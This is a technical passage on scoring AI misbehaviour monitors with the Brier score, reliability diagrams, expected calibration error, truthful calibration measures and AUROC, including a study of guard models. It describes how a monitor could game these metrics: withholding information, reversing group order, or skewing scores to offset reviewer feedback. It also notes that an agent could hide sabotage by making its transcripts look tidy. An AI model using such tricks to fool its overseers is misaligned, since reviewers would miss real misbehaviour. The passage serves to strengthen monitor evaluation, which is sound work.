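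### The skill score

For the Brier score, the formula for the skill score is

skill = 1 − B(monitor) / B(reference).

With the base rate as the reference, the Brier skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. The honest monitor's skill is 0.31, the constant monitor's is 0, and the inflated monitor's is −5.9. Negative skill means that a monitor's miscalibration raises its Brier score by more than its resolution lowers it. Such a monitor can still have information, but its probabilities, taken at face value, score worse than the base rate.

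Skill scores are generally not proper, but Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, explain when the Brier skill score is proper. If the base rate comes from other data, the skill score's denominator is fixed and the skill score is proper, like the Brier score. If the base rate comes from the test sample, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. A monitoring team can avoid the problem by choosing the reference base rate before the test.

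Jolliffe and Stephenson's title refers to a separate result. They prove that no proper score that averages over individual cases can be equitable, meaning that it gives all uninformative constant forecasts the same expected value. A monitor that always answers 0.5 is as uninformative as the silent monitor, but its skill is −24, compared with −0.01 for the silent monitor. Siegert also considers the base rate a poor reference in many cases, because it makes forecasts look more valuable than they are when a better fallback is easily available. For a monitor, that fallback might be a keyword search or a probe that takes little compute.

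### Why neither term works as a target

The Brier score is proper, but its individual components are not. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the base rate is always a reliable forecast. If a developer selects monitors on reliability alone, the constant monitor therefore gets a perfect reliability term even if it is concealing group C.

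Resolution has the opposite weakness, because its formula doesn't contain the reported scores, which only determine how transcripts are grouped. A monitor that gave 0.99 to group A and 0.01 to group C would have the same resolution as the honest monitor. A monitor can even reach the maximum without any knowledge, by adding random digits in the sixth decimal place so that no two transcripts share a score. Each transcript then forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and resolution rises to 0.0099, the same as uncertainty. The Brier score hardly changes, because the reliability penalty rises by the same amount.

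Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score splits in this way, with the rule's own excess penalty replacing the squared distances. For the log score, that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the log score, uncertainty in the example is 0.056, the honest and inflated monitors both have a resolution of 0.027, and the inflated monitor's reliability penalty is 0.218. Distinguishing the 9,000 transcripts in group A as safer than average accounts for 23% of the resolution under the log score but only 2% under the Brier score.

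So there is no single measure of how much a monitor can tell apart, but some comparisons hold under every rule. If one monitor's scores can be used to simulate another's, perhaps with added random draws, Bröcker calls the first sufficient for the second, and the first has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. The honest monitor is sufficient for both the red-flag monitor, which identifies only group C, and the screening monitor, which identifies only group A. Neither of those two is sufficient for the other, so their order can depend on the rule, as it did when the bounded score reversed the Brier score's ranking.

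### Drawing and reading the diagram

A reliability diagram shows the same information graphically. Each point represents a bin of transcripts with similar scores. Its horizontal position is the bin's average score, and its vertical position is the observed share of misbehaviour. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of transcripts in each bin. Resolution is the same average, but with distances measured to a horizontal line at the base rate. A histogram of the scores usually goes underneath, because otherwise a point that represents 100 transcripts looks the same as one that represents 9,000.

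Scores are too high where points fall below the diagonal and too low where points fall above it. If a monitor's scores are too close to 0 and 1, its line is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. The constant monitor appears as a single point on the diagonal.

The inflated monitor's three points, at (0.09, 0.001), (0.80, 0.04) and (0.99, 0.55), form a curve that lies far below the diagonal. A shifted base rate typically produces this shape. If the base rate rises from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the odds of misbehaviour, p/(1 − p), go up by a factor of 99 in every group. Applying that factor to the honest scores of 0.001, 0.04 and 0.55 gives 0.090, 0.805 and 0.992, almost exactly the inflated monitor's scores. An honest monitor can therefore become inflated if it is calibrated on a test set in which half the transcripts contain misbehaviour and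 then used where one in a hundred does. Dividing the inflated monitor's odds by 99 brings its scores back to 0.001, 0.039 and 0.50.

### Everything in the bottom corner

Weather agencies often use ten equal bins. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, an online tool from the US weather agency, has bins with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. These bins suit rain forecasts, but at a base rate of 1% they put 9,900 of the honest monitor's 10,000 transcripts in the first bin. Groups A and B merge into one point whose average score and observed frequency are both 0.45%, and group C is the only other point.

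On a plot 10 centimetres wide, group A would be a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, group B would be 4 millimetres from it, and the review threshold of 0.02 would be halfway between the edge and group B. If the monitor reported 0.01 for group A, ten times too high, the merged point would move by less than a millimetre.

A log-odds scale, which plots ln(p/(1 − p)) on both axes, spreads out the low scores. The honest monitor's groups are at −6.9, −3.2 and 0.2. The scale also makes errors easier to recognise. A shifted base rate becomes a line parallel to the diagonal, and the inflated monitor's points are all between 4.4 and 4.6 units below the diagonal (the logarithm of 99 is 4.6). Exaggeration in both directions becomes a line with a slope below 1. However, a bin with no observed misbehaviour cannot be plotted, because the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity. A simpler fix is to keep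 the ordinary frequencies but enlarge the low end of the plot and use finer bins there, for example with edges at 0.002, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2.

### What bins and chance do to the numbers

With ten equal bins, the honest monitor's resolution is 0.0029 instead of 0.0031, the same as that of the red-flag monitor, which can't tell groups A and B apart. Binning removes the distinction between these groups, which the reviewers needed most.

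The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the difference comes from the variance of the scores within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes. In their example, 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual, the three-term sum was up to 25% too high with few bins. Both reliability and resolution grew as they added bins. They suggest counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution much less sensitive to bin width.

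Even the treatment of bin edges can change the resolution. With five equal bins, the inflated monitor's score of 0.80 for group B falls exactly on an edge. If the score is put in the lower bin, the monitor's resolution is 0.0031. If it is put in the upper bin, groups B and C merge and the resolution falls to 0.0007. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) found a similar problem in real rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 92 days. Diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts didn't solve the problem, because many forecasts can share the value at an edge. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that the freedom to choose bins "enables the analyst to fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)".

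Chance adds a bias of its own. Even if a monitor is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin will usually miss the true one by a little, and squaring the gaps makes them all count as penalties. For a test of N transcripts, the reliability term of a calibrated monitor is on average about

(1/N) Σ mₖ(1 − mₖ),

with one term in the sum for each bin. For the honest monitor and 1,000 transcripts this is 0.0003, when the true value is 0. If an evaluator put each of the ten transcripts from group C in a bin of its own, it would be 0.0025, nearly as large as the monitor's whole resolution.

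### Correcting the bias and showing the noise

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, estimate this bias from the data and subtract it. If a bin has nₖ transcripts and oₖ of them misbehave, the corrected reliability term is

reliability − (1/N) Σ oₖ(nₖ − oₖ) / (nₖ(nₖ − 1)),

where the sum leaves out bins with a single transcript. The same amount comes off resolution, and a small addition to both resolution and uncertainty keeps the total unchanged. Ferro and Fricker also prove that no estimate can be entirely free of bias.

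*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the correction on 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts. The true reliability term was 0.034. On average, the ordinary estimate was 0.0032 too high and the corrected estimate was 0.0012 too low. The correction also reduced the average error in the resolution term from 0.0032 to 0.0003, but the corrected terms varied slightly more from sample to sample and can be negative.

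A corrected total still doesn't show which points in the diagram to trust. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, add consistency bars, which show how far each point could stray from the diagonal by chance. To compute them, assume that every reported score is correct, draw a random outcome for each transcript with that probability, and work out the frequency in each bin. After many repetitions, the bar covers the middle 90%, say, of the simulated frequencies. For the honest monitor and a test of 1,000 transcripts, the bars would be:

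| Group | Transcripts | Score | Misbehaving transcripts within the bar | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.001 | 0 to 3 | 0% to 0.3% |
| B | 90 | 0.04 | 1 to 7 | 1.1% to 7.8% |
| C | 10 | 0.55 | 3 to 8 | 30% to 80% |

These bars are so wide that if the true rate in group A were 0.3%, three times what the monitor reports, the point would still be inside its bar in about seven tests out of ten. A diagram with every point inside its bar is therefore weak evidence of calibration when the test set contains only ten cases of misbehaviour.

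The bars also depend on the assumption that the transcripts are independent. Runs of the same agent on the same task often succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the bars show.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The method of Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan removes the choice of bins. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of misbehaviour, and it finds the non-decreasing curve that fits the outcomes best, a technique called isotonic regression. The algorithm, known as pool-adjacent-violators, is simple:

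1. Sort the transcripts by score and compute the observed frequency at each distinct score.
2. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, merge the two groups and give both their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.
4. Plot the final frequencies against the original scores and connect the points.

Here is a made-up test of 1,000 transcripts with ten cases of misbehaviour:

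| Score | Transcripts | Misbehaving | Observed frequency | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.125% |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.125% |
| 0.03 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 3.125% |
| 0.10 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 3.125% |
| 0.20 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 10% |

The frequency falls from 0.2% to 0% and again from 4% to 1.7%, so the algorithm merges each pair. The resulting flat stretches serve as the bins.

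The merged frequencies also serve as the recalibrated scores in Siegert's formula. In this example, reliability is 0.00084, resolution is 0.00046 and uncertainty is 0.00990. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the Brier score of 0.01028. On these transcripts, the original scores do slightly worse than reporting 1% for every transcript, and the recalibrated scores would do slightly better.

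Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for any proper score, the terms always add up exactly and neither reliability nor resolution can be negative. If the observed frequencies already rise with the score, as they do for the honest and inflated monitors, the Brier terms are the same as Murphy's. The isotonic version is harder to game. If a monitor reversed the order of the groups, it would keep its full resolution in Murphy's version, but the isotonic algorithm would merge all the groups into one bin, reducing resolution to zero. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) states Murphy's identity, including an isotonic form, for classifiers that assign several labels at once, which would suit a monitor with separate scores for sabotage and cheating.

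The rain forecasts for Niamey show what the decomposition adds to a single score. Forecasts from the European weather centre's set of 52 model runs had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate, although their resolution was 0.044. A statistical correction reduced the reliability penalty from 0.066 to 0.018, but it also reduced resolution to 0.030. The overall score improved to 0.232 because the penalty fell by more than resolution did, so anyone judging by resolution alone would have rejected the correction.

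The decomposition can also change which forecaster looks more promising. In the solar-flare comparison from the previous section, the Korean agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that Dublin had the higher resolution, 0.052 against 0.035, but scored worse overall because its reliability penalty was 0.034 against Korea's 0.007. If both sets of forecasts were recalibrated on the same data, Dublin's score would be 0.159 and Korea's 0.176.

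Such projections are somewhat too optimistic. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the recalibrated scores have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, but this doesn't guarantee zero error on new transcripts. Bröcker's later paper *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that decomposing a sample's score generally overestimates the gain from recalibration. To estimate the actual gain, a team has to fit the recalibration curve on one set of transcripts and measure the score on another.

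In simulations, the isotonic curve estimated the true frequencies more accurately than fixed bins in nearly every setting. The exception was an almost flat true curve, for which using very few bins was slightly more accurate. A weak monitor of rare misbehaviour may well have such a curve.

The assumption that risk rises with the score can also be wrong. If an agent hides sabotage by making its transcript look unusually tidy, the lowest scores could be riskier than those just above them. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results in such cases. The diagram would show a flat stretch where risk actually falls as the score rises. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), a flat stretch indicates a lack of reliability. A long one at the low end is therefore a reason to look at the raw frequencies there and to read some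 of the transcripts with the lowest scores.

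## Why expected calibration error can be lowered by withholding information

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a reliability diagram into one number: the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal. With each group's share wₖ, average score rₖ and observed frequency mₖ as before,

ECE = Σ wₖ|rₖ − mₖ|.

The inflated monitor's expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.089 + 0.09 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 0.44 = 0.153, so its scores are wrong by 15 percentage points on average. The silent monitor's error is 0.010. The honest monitor and the constant monitor both have an error of 0, provided the counts of misbehaviour are exactly as expected. Murphy's reliability term averages the squares of these distances.

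In a real test they don't, and chance breaks the tie in favour of the constant monitor.

### How chance penalises the honest monitor

If the sizes of the three groups are fixed and only the outcomes vary, the number of misbehaving transcripts will differ from its expected value by an average of 2.4 in group A, 4.7 in group B and 4.0 in group C. ECE adds up these differences regardless of direction, so the honest monitor's expected ECE is about 11 in 10,000, or 0.0011. The constant monitor puts every transcript in one group, so differences in opposite directions cancel. The total differs from its expected value by 6.6 on average, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.0007.

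Suppose a test finds 12 cases in group A, 32 in group B and 56 in group C. The honest monitor's predictions are off by 3, 4 and 1 cases, which gives an ECE of 0.0008. The constant monitor's ECE is 0 because the total of 100 cases matches its prediction.

The constant monitor's ECE is never higher than the honest monitor's, because the absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values. In about two tests out of three, it is lower. The gap is wider in a smaller test, where with 1,000 transcripts the expected ECE is 0.0035 for the honest monitor and 0.0021 for the constant one. The constant monitor can have the lower expected ECE even if its report differs from the base rate. If it reported 0.0105 for every transcript, it would be miscalibrated as well as uninformative, but its expected ECE in the larger test would be 0.0008, still below the honest monitor's.

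The problem is worse when scores are more detailed. If the honest monitor gave each transcript a slightly different score, ECE would compare each score with a single outcome. It would then equal the average absolute error, which is lower for the silent monitor than for the honest one.

Researchers usually deal with this by binning similar scores. With ten equal bins, the honest monitor's expected ECE is 0.0009, which is still higher than the constant monitor's. Bins also allow errors to cancel. Suppose a reversed monitor reports 0.005 for group A, 0 for group B and 0.55 for group C, so that it scores the slightly odd transcripts in B as safer than the ordinary ones in A. Groups A and B share the lowest bin, where the scores add up to 45 expected cases, which is the correct number. Ignoring chance variation, the reversed monitor's binned ECE is therefore 0, although reviewers who trusted it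 would skip all 36 cases in group B.

### Averaging never raises the error

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that the problem goes well beyond ECE. They call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected error by reporting the true probabilities. This is properness applied to an error computed on a whole test instead of a penalty for each case.

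In one example of ECE failing, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them truthfully never gives the same report twice, so ECE compares each report with a single outcome. The gap between report and outcome is always at least 1/3 and averages 0.48, however large the test. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has only the sampling error of one large group, about 0.004 with 10,000 cases. Always saying slightly more than 0.5 also gives a lower ECE than reporting the true probabilities, so ECE can rank a miscalibrated forecaster above a perfectly calibrated one.

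They prove that replacing every report with the average of all the reports never raises ECE, with or without bins, whatever the reports and outcomes. It often lowers ECE. The same is true of the reliability term.

Withholding information can also lower two newer measures that avoid bins. The distance to calibration is roughly how far the reports would have to move to become calibrated. The smooth calibration error measures patterns in the forecaster's errors, but only those that change gradually with the score. Small changes in the reports change both measures only slightly, so tiny differences between scores can't raise them the way they raise ECE. But a forecaster still does at least as well on both by reporting the average probability for every case. In the smallest example, two cases have true probabilities of 25% and 75%. The expected smooth calibration error is 0.234 for a forecaster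 who reports those numbers and 0.188 for one who reports 50% for both.

The Brier score is truthful, but it can't replace a calibration measure. Hartline and colleagues require a calibration measure to be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks to zero as the test grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score isn't complete, because the honest monitor's score stays at 0.0068 however large the test is. A reader can't tell from that number alone whether the monitor is calibrated.

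### Repairing old errors with new ones

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has another way to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three-event blocks. The first event is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the number of heads is typically about 4 away from 50, which gives an ECE of about 0.013.

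A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the coin comes up heads, it says 50% again for the event that cannot happen, and if tails, it says 50% for the event that is certain. Either way, exactly one of the two events given 50% happens, so the forecaster finishes with an ECE of 0. It has to misreport a third of the events to do this, each time claiming complete uncertainty about something it already knows, and its Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

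Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so the effect is not specific to this sequence. Over T forecasts, a truthful forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows at least as fast as the square root of T. Another strategy keeps the error down to a power of the logarithm of T, which is far smaller when T is large.

Most monitors score transcripts without feedback on earlier cases. But a deployed monitor could be in the strategic forecaster's position if its developers give it the reviewers' findings. Suppose 60 of the first 100 transcripts scored 0.55 turn out to contain misbehaviour, five more than expected. The monitor could restore its calibration by also giving 0.55 to nine transcripts that it can identify as harmless, since 60 out of 109 is 55%. The reviewers would then read nine harmless transcripts only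 because the monitor was correcting its calibration.

Haghtalab and colleagues address this by computing the smooth calibration error on a random half of the forecasts and averaging over all possible selections. The forecaster can't know which past errors will count, so it gains little by skewing later forecasts to offset them. Under this measure, telling the truth is optimal up to a constant factor.

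Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study measures that limit what people lose by acting on forecasts. One such measure, U-calibration, is the most that any decision-maker could lose by following the forecasts instead of the best single fixed probability. They find that it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. They also prove that no complete measure can both limit these losses and be even approximately truthful for every sequence. The conflict largely disappears if each true probability contains a little random noise. For that case, they propose adding up the errors of all forecasts below a threshold, taking the worst threshold, and averaging the result over random selections of the forecasts.

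### The averaged two-bin error

When all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes, as in an ordinary test of a monitor, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues achieve it with a measure called the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For N transcripts with scores r and outcomes y:

1. Draw a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and divide the transcripts into those with scores below q and the rest.
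2. In each bin, add up r − y over all transcripts and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by N².
4. Average the result over all possible values of q.

As a formula,

ATB = average over q of [(Σ(r − y) for r < q)² + (Σ(r − y) for r ≥ q)²] / N².

Squaring the total miss in each bin removes the incentive to move transcripts between bins, because variances of independent outcomes add, unlike expected absolute misses. If a monitor reports the true probabilities, the total difference between outcomes and reported probabilities in each bin departs from zero only by chance. Its expected square is the variance of the number of misbehaving transcripts in that bin, which for independent outcomes is the sum of p(1 − p) over those transcripts. Adding the two bins gives the sum over all transcripts, wherever the boundary falls, so moving transcripts from one bin to the other does not lower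 the expected score.

If the scores are not the true probabilities, the chance part stays the same and each bin adds the square of its expected error:

expected ATB = (ATB with p in place of y) + Σp(1 − p)/N².

The first term can't be negative and is zero for a truthful monitor, so no report has a lower expected ATB than a truthful one. ECE with squared distances lacks this property only because it divides each bin's squared total by the bin's size, which favours large bins.

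The formula still allows ties. In the example with probabilities of 25% and 75%, the truthful forecaster and the one who says 50% twice both have an expected ATB of 0.094. With fixed group sizes, the honest and constant monitors also tie, and each would win about half of the tests. The tie disappears if the test draws its transcripts at random. A test with 120 transcripts from group C instead of 100 will contain about 11 extra cases, and only the honest monitor's scores account for them. Hartline and colleagues prove that the truth is then the only best report. For a calibrated monitor, the expected ATB is the Brier score divided by N, so ATB ranks calibrated monitors in the same order as the Brier score.

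Drawing q uniformly between 0 and 1 suits rare misbehaviour poorly, because few boundaries fall among the low scores that matter most. The proof works for any binning method that ignores the outcomes, so a team could instead draw the boundary uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1. The table shows both versions for random tests of 10,000 transcripts, in millionths, beside the binned ECE without the effect of chance.

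| Monitor | ECE, ten equal bins | ATB, even boundary | ATB, logarithmic boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Constant (0.01) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0.83 | 6.7 |
| Silent (0) | 0.010 | 101 | 101 |
| Inflated | 0.153 | 14,900 | 19,700 |

With the even boundary, the reversed monitor looks better than the constant one. The logarithmic boundary reveals the reversal, because almost a quarter of the boundaries then fall between group A's score and group B's. However, this version can't separate scores below 0.001. Hartline and colleagues suggest another truthful version, which sorts the transcripts by score and divides them into bins of equal size.

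ATB is easy to compute, since a program only has to sort the scores and go through them once in each direction. But its guarantee depends on the outcomes being independent. If several runs of an agent on the same task tend to misbehave together, the variance of their total is no longer the sum of their variances. A monitor could then lower its expected error by giving those runs slightly different scores, so that the boundary sometimes separates them.

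### Where exact truthfulness stops

Hartline and colleagues left open whether an exactly truthful measure also exists for forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no such measure is both complete and sound. They mention two manuscripts by Dewasurendra that independently reach related results.

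The simplest version of the argument assumes that the order of the forecasts doesn't affect the measure. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of n fair coins will land heads, and then predicts n events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, all the coins land tails. A truthful forecaster will then have said 50% n times for events that never happened and 100% n times for events that did, so the record looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% instead, half of the events given 50% will have happened, and the record looks perfect. For large n, any complete and sound measure gives the second record the lower error. A forecaster who lies only in this case therefore has a lower expected error than one who always tells the truth. The full proof drops the assumption about order. It changes a miscalibrated record into a calibrated one, one forecast at a time, and finds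 a step at which lying must lower the expected error.

The opportunity is extremely rare. With 20 coins, it comes up about once in a million sequences. Gokul and colleagues prove that the gain from lying can never be zero for a long sequence, but their lower bound on it shrinks exponentially as the sequence grows. They also give a recipe that comes very close to truthfulness:

max(error − allowance, 0) + small weight × Brier score.

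The error can be the smooth calibration error. The allowance covers what chance alone would normally produce, so a truthful forecaster has almost no excess error to reduce, and the Brier score penalises lies directly. Both the allowance and the weight on the Brier score shrink as the sequence grows. The ratio of the truthful forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error then approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. The impossibility result therefore matters little in practice for a monitor that receives feedback over many thousands of transcripts.

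Monitors that give separate probabilities for several kinds of misbehaviour need a version of the error that handles more than two outcomes. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that computing a squared binned error of the same kind for each label and averaging the results is enough.

A common shortcut checks only the label with the highest reported probability, but this is not truthful even with the squared error. Suppose a transcript has a 50% chance of being innocent, a 40% chance of containing cheating and a 10% chance of containing sabotage. A monitor that truthfully names "innocent" at 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it instead names sabotage as the top label, at just over a third, the expected error falls to about 0.14, because it is easier to predict whether an unlikely label will be correct. Lu and colleagues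 restore truthfulness by adding the share of wrong top labels, divided by the number of cases.

In tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between the usual binned ECE and predictive quality, while the relationship kept its direction under the truthful measures.

### What ECE is still good for

ECE's one clear advantage over ATB is that it is easier to interpret. An ECE of 0.153 can be read directly as 15.3 percentage points, but a reviewer needs a comparison to interpret an ATB of 0.0149.

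ECE also limits how much a team can lose by taking miscalibrated scores at face value, a result that Hartline and colleagues credit to earlier work. With a simple review threshold c, a group with a score r above c and a true rate m below it gets an unnecessary review. This wastes c − m per transcript, which is less than the r − m per transcript that the group contributes to ECE. For the inflated monitor, the loss from miscalibration, measured in missed cases, can be at most 1,529 per 10,000 transcripts. At the threshold of 0.02, the actual loss is 171. The limit doesn't cover the loss from missing information.

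The reduction in ECE from withholding information is also small in absolute terms. By reporting 0.01 for everything, the honest monitor would lower its expected ECE by 0.0004 and raise its Brier score by 0.0031. ECE does no harm if a team chooses monitors by a proper score and uses ECE only to measure miscalibration. The team should fix the bins in advance and report the ECE that a perfectly calibrated monitor with the same scores would get by chance. The simulation used to produce consistency bars can estimate this value. If the team instead selects or trains monitors to minimise ECE, uninformative scores have an advantage.

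### Guard models measured with ECE

Guard models, which are closely related to misbehaviour monitors, are language models that label a user's prompt or another model's response as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (October 2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on public datasets, using ECE as their main measure of calibration. They computed each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words for the two labels, and compared confidence with accuracy in 15 equal bins.

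All nine models were poorly calibrated on average. On prompts, the lowest average ECE was 14.4%, for WildGuard, and the highest was 28.5%, for Llama-Guard. On responses, the averages ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. Errors this large can't be due to chance in datasets of this size, so ECE worked as a diagnostic here.

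Average ECE was much less suitable for ranking the models. Two of the seven prompt datasets contained only unsafe prompts, 100 in one and 239 in the other. On such a dataset, a model that calls every prompt unsafe with 100% confidence gets an ECE of 0, even if it can't tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. WildGuard's lowest and third-lowest ECEs, 4.4% and 6.3%, were on these two datasets. Without them, its average rises to 18.1%, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive ranks first with 15.5%.

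Contextual calibration, one of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried, shows the problem more clearly. It gives the model an empty input, treats the answer as bias and divides that bias out of every other answer. Given a single space, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199. This raises a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%. On the two datasets with only unsafe prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe, ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

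ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On prompts written to get round safety training, WildGuard had an F score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues treat as a reliability concern. With that F score, at most 13% of the answers can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers. If both figures are right, most of the ECE must come from correct answers given with too little confidence, which is a much less dangerous fault.

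Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss calibration errors completely when it is computed from confidence in the chosen label instead of the probability of "unsafe". Suppose a guard model gives half of the prompts a 20% probability of being unsafe when the true rate is 30%, and the other half 80% when the true rate is 90%. It underestimates the probability by ten percentage points in both halves. But its confidence in the chosen label is always 80%, and its accuracy is 70% in the first half and 90% in the second, which averages to 80%, so its ECE is 0.

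Liu and colleagues warn against choosing a guard model on calibration alone, and they report F scores alongside ECE. But the F score depends only on the final labels, so neither number measures how much information the probabilities carry. A Brier or log score computed from the same outputs would have measured this.

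## What AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate reward

A monitor that gives every transcript the same score can have a perfect expected calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. AUROC therefore doesn't reward withholding information. It measures only how well the scores separate misbehaving transcripts from innocent ones, so exaggerating the scores without changing their order lowers neither AUROC nor the main alternative, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The detection rate also ignores most of the order.

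### From thresholds to a curve

ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic. To draw a ROC curve, lower the alarm threshold step by step and plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each step. The honest monitor gives four points:

| Transcripts flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Group C | 0.45% | 55% |
| Groups B and C | 9.2% | 91% |
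| All | 100% | 100% |

Straight lines join the points because a team can reach any position between two of them by flagging a random part of the next group. AUROC is the area under the curve. The three strips under this curve have areas of 0.001, 0.064 and 0.867, so the AUROC is 0.932.

Comparing pairs of transcripts gives the same number. A misbehaving transcript from group C scores higher than 9,855 of the 9,900 innocent transcripts and ties with the other 45. If a tie counts as half a win, it wins 99.8% of its comparisons. A misbehaving transcript from group B wins 95.2%, and one from group A wins 45.4%. Weighting these rates by the number of cases in each group (55 in C, 36 in B and 9 in A) gives 0.932.

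The last strip, which covers false-alarm rates from 9.2% to 100%, makes up 93% of the area. At those rates, reviewers would be reading thousands of ordinary-looking transcripts.

### The order counts and the numbers don't

The inflated monitor also has an AUROC of 0.932. To see why, write AUROC as the average, over all pairs of a misbehaving transcript i and an innocent transcript j, of

1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½·1(sᵢ = sⱼ),

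where s is the score. Now replace every score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing. Then g(sᵢ) is greater than g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ is greater than sⱼ, and the two are equal exactly when the original scores were equal. Every term stays the same, and so does the average.

A monitor could divide all its probabilities by a thousand, or move them all above 0.9 in the same order, and its AUROC would stay the same. No single set of reported probabilities is therefore best under AUROC. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes this point about agents that estimate their own chance of success.

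Probabilities can also improve while the ranking stays poor. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, predicted whether a language model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. When their method used only a single running score as evidence, it had a better Brier score than a moving-average baseline in all nine settings, but its AUROC was below that of the best simple baseline in eight of them. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the improvement in the probabilities.

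The proof holds only if g is *strictly* increasing, which rounding is not. Suppose monitors must round their scores to the nearest tenth. The honest monitor's 0.001 and 0.04 both become 0.0, so groups A and B merge and its AUROC falls to 0.773. The inflated monitor's scores become 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, which are still distinct, so its AUROC stays at 0.932. With a coarse scale and rare misbehaviour, exaggerating therefore gives a monitor a higher AUROC than honest reporting, instead of the same one. Asking for scores with more digits, or on a log-odds scale, removes this incentive.

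AUROC does catch some errors that calibration measures miss. The reversed monitor, which swaps groups A and B, has a binned calibration error of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.613.

### When the true order is the best order

*Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) works out when AUROC rewards an honest ranking, even if it can't reward honest probabilities.

Take two transcripts, i and j, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of misbehaving and innocent transcripts in the test. The pair affects AUROC only if exactly one of the two contains misbehaviour. If that one is i, ranking i above j instead of below it adds 1/(n₁n₀). If it is j, the same choice subtracts 1/(n₁n₀). The expected gain from ranking i higher is therefore

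E[(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (n₁n₀)],

where y is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise.

If the number of misbehaving transcripts is known in advance, n₁n₀ is a constant, and the gain is positive exactly when i has the higher probability. The true order then maximises every pair's contribution, so no other order has a higher expected AUROC. Byrne mentions a prediction contest on Kaggle that met this condition because the organisers told competitors that exactly half of the 8,960 outcomes were positive.

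The true order is also best if the outcomes are independent. When exactly one of i and j contains misbehaviour, n₁ is one more than the number of cases among the other transcripts, and that number is independent of which of the two does. So the expected gain is again pᵢ − pⱼ times a positive constant.

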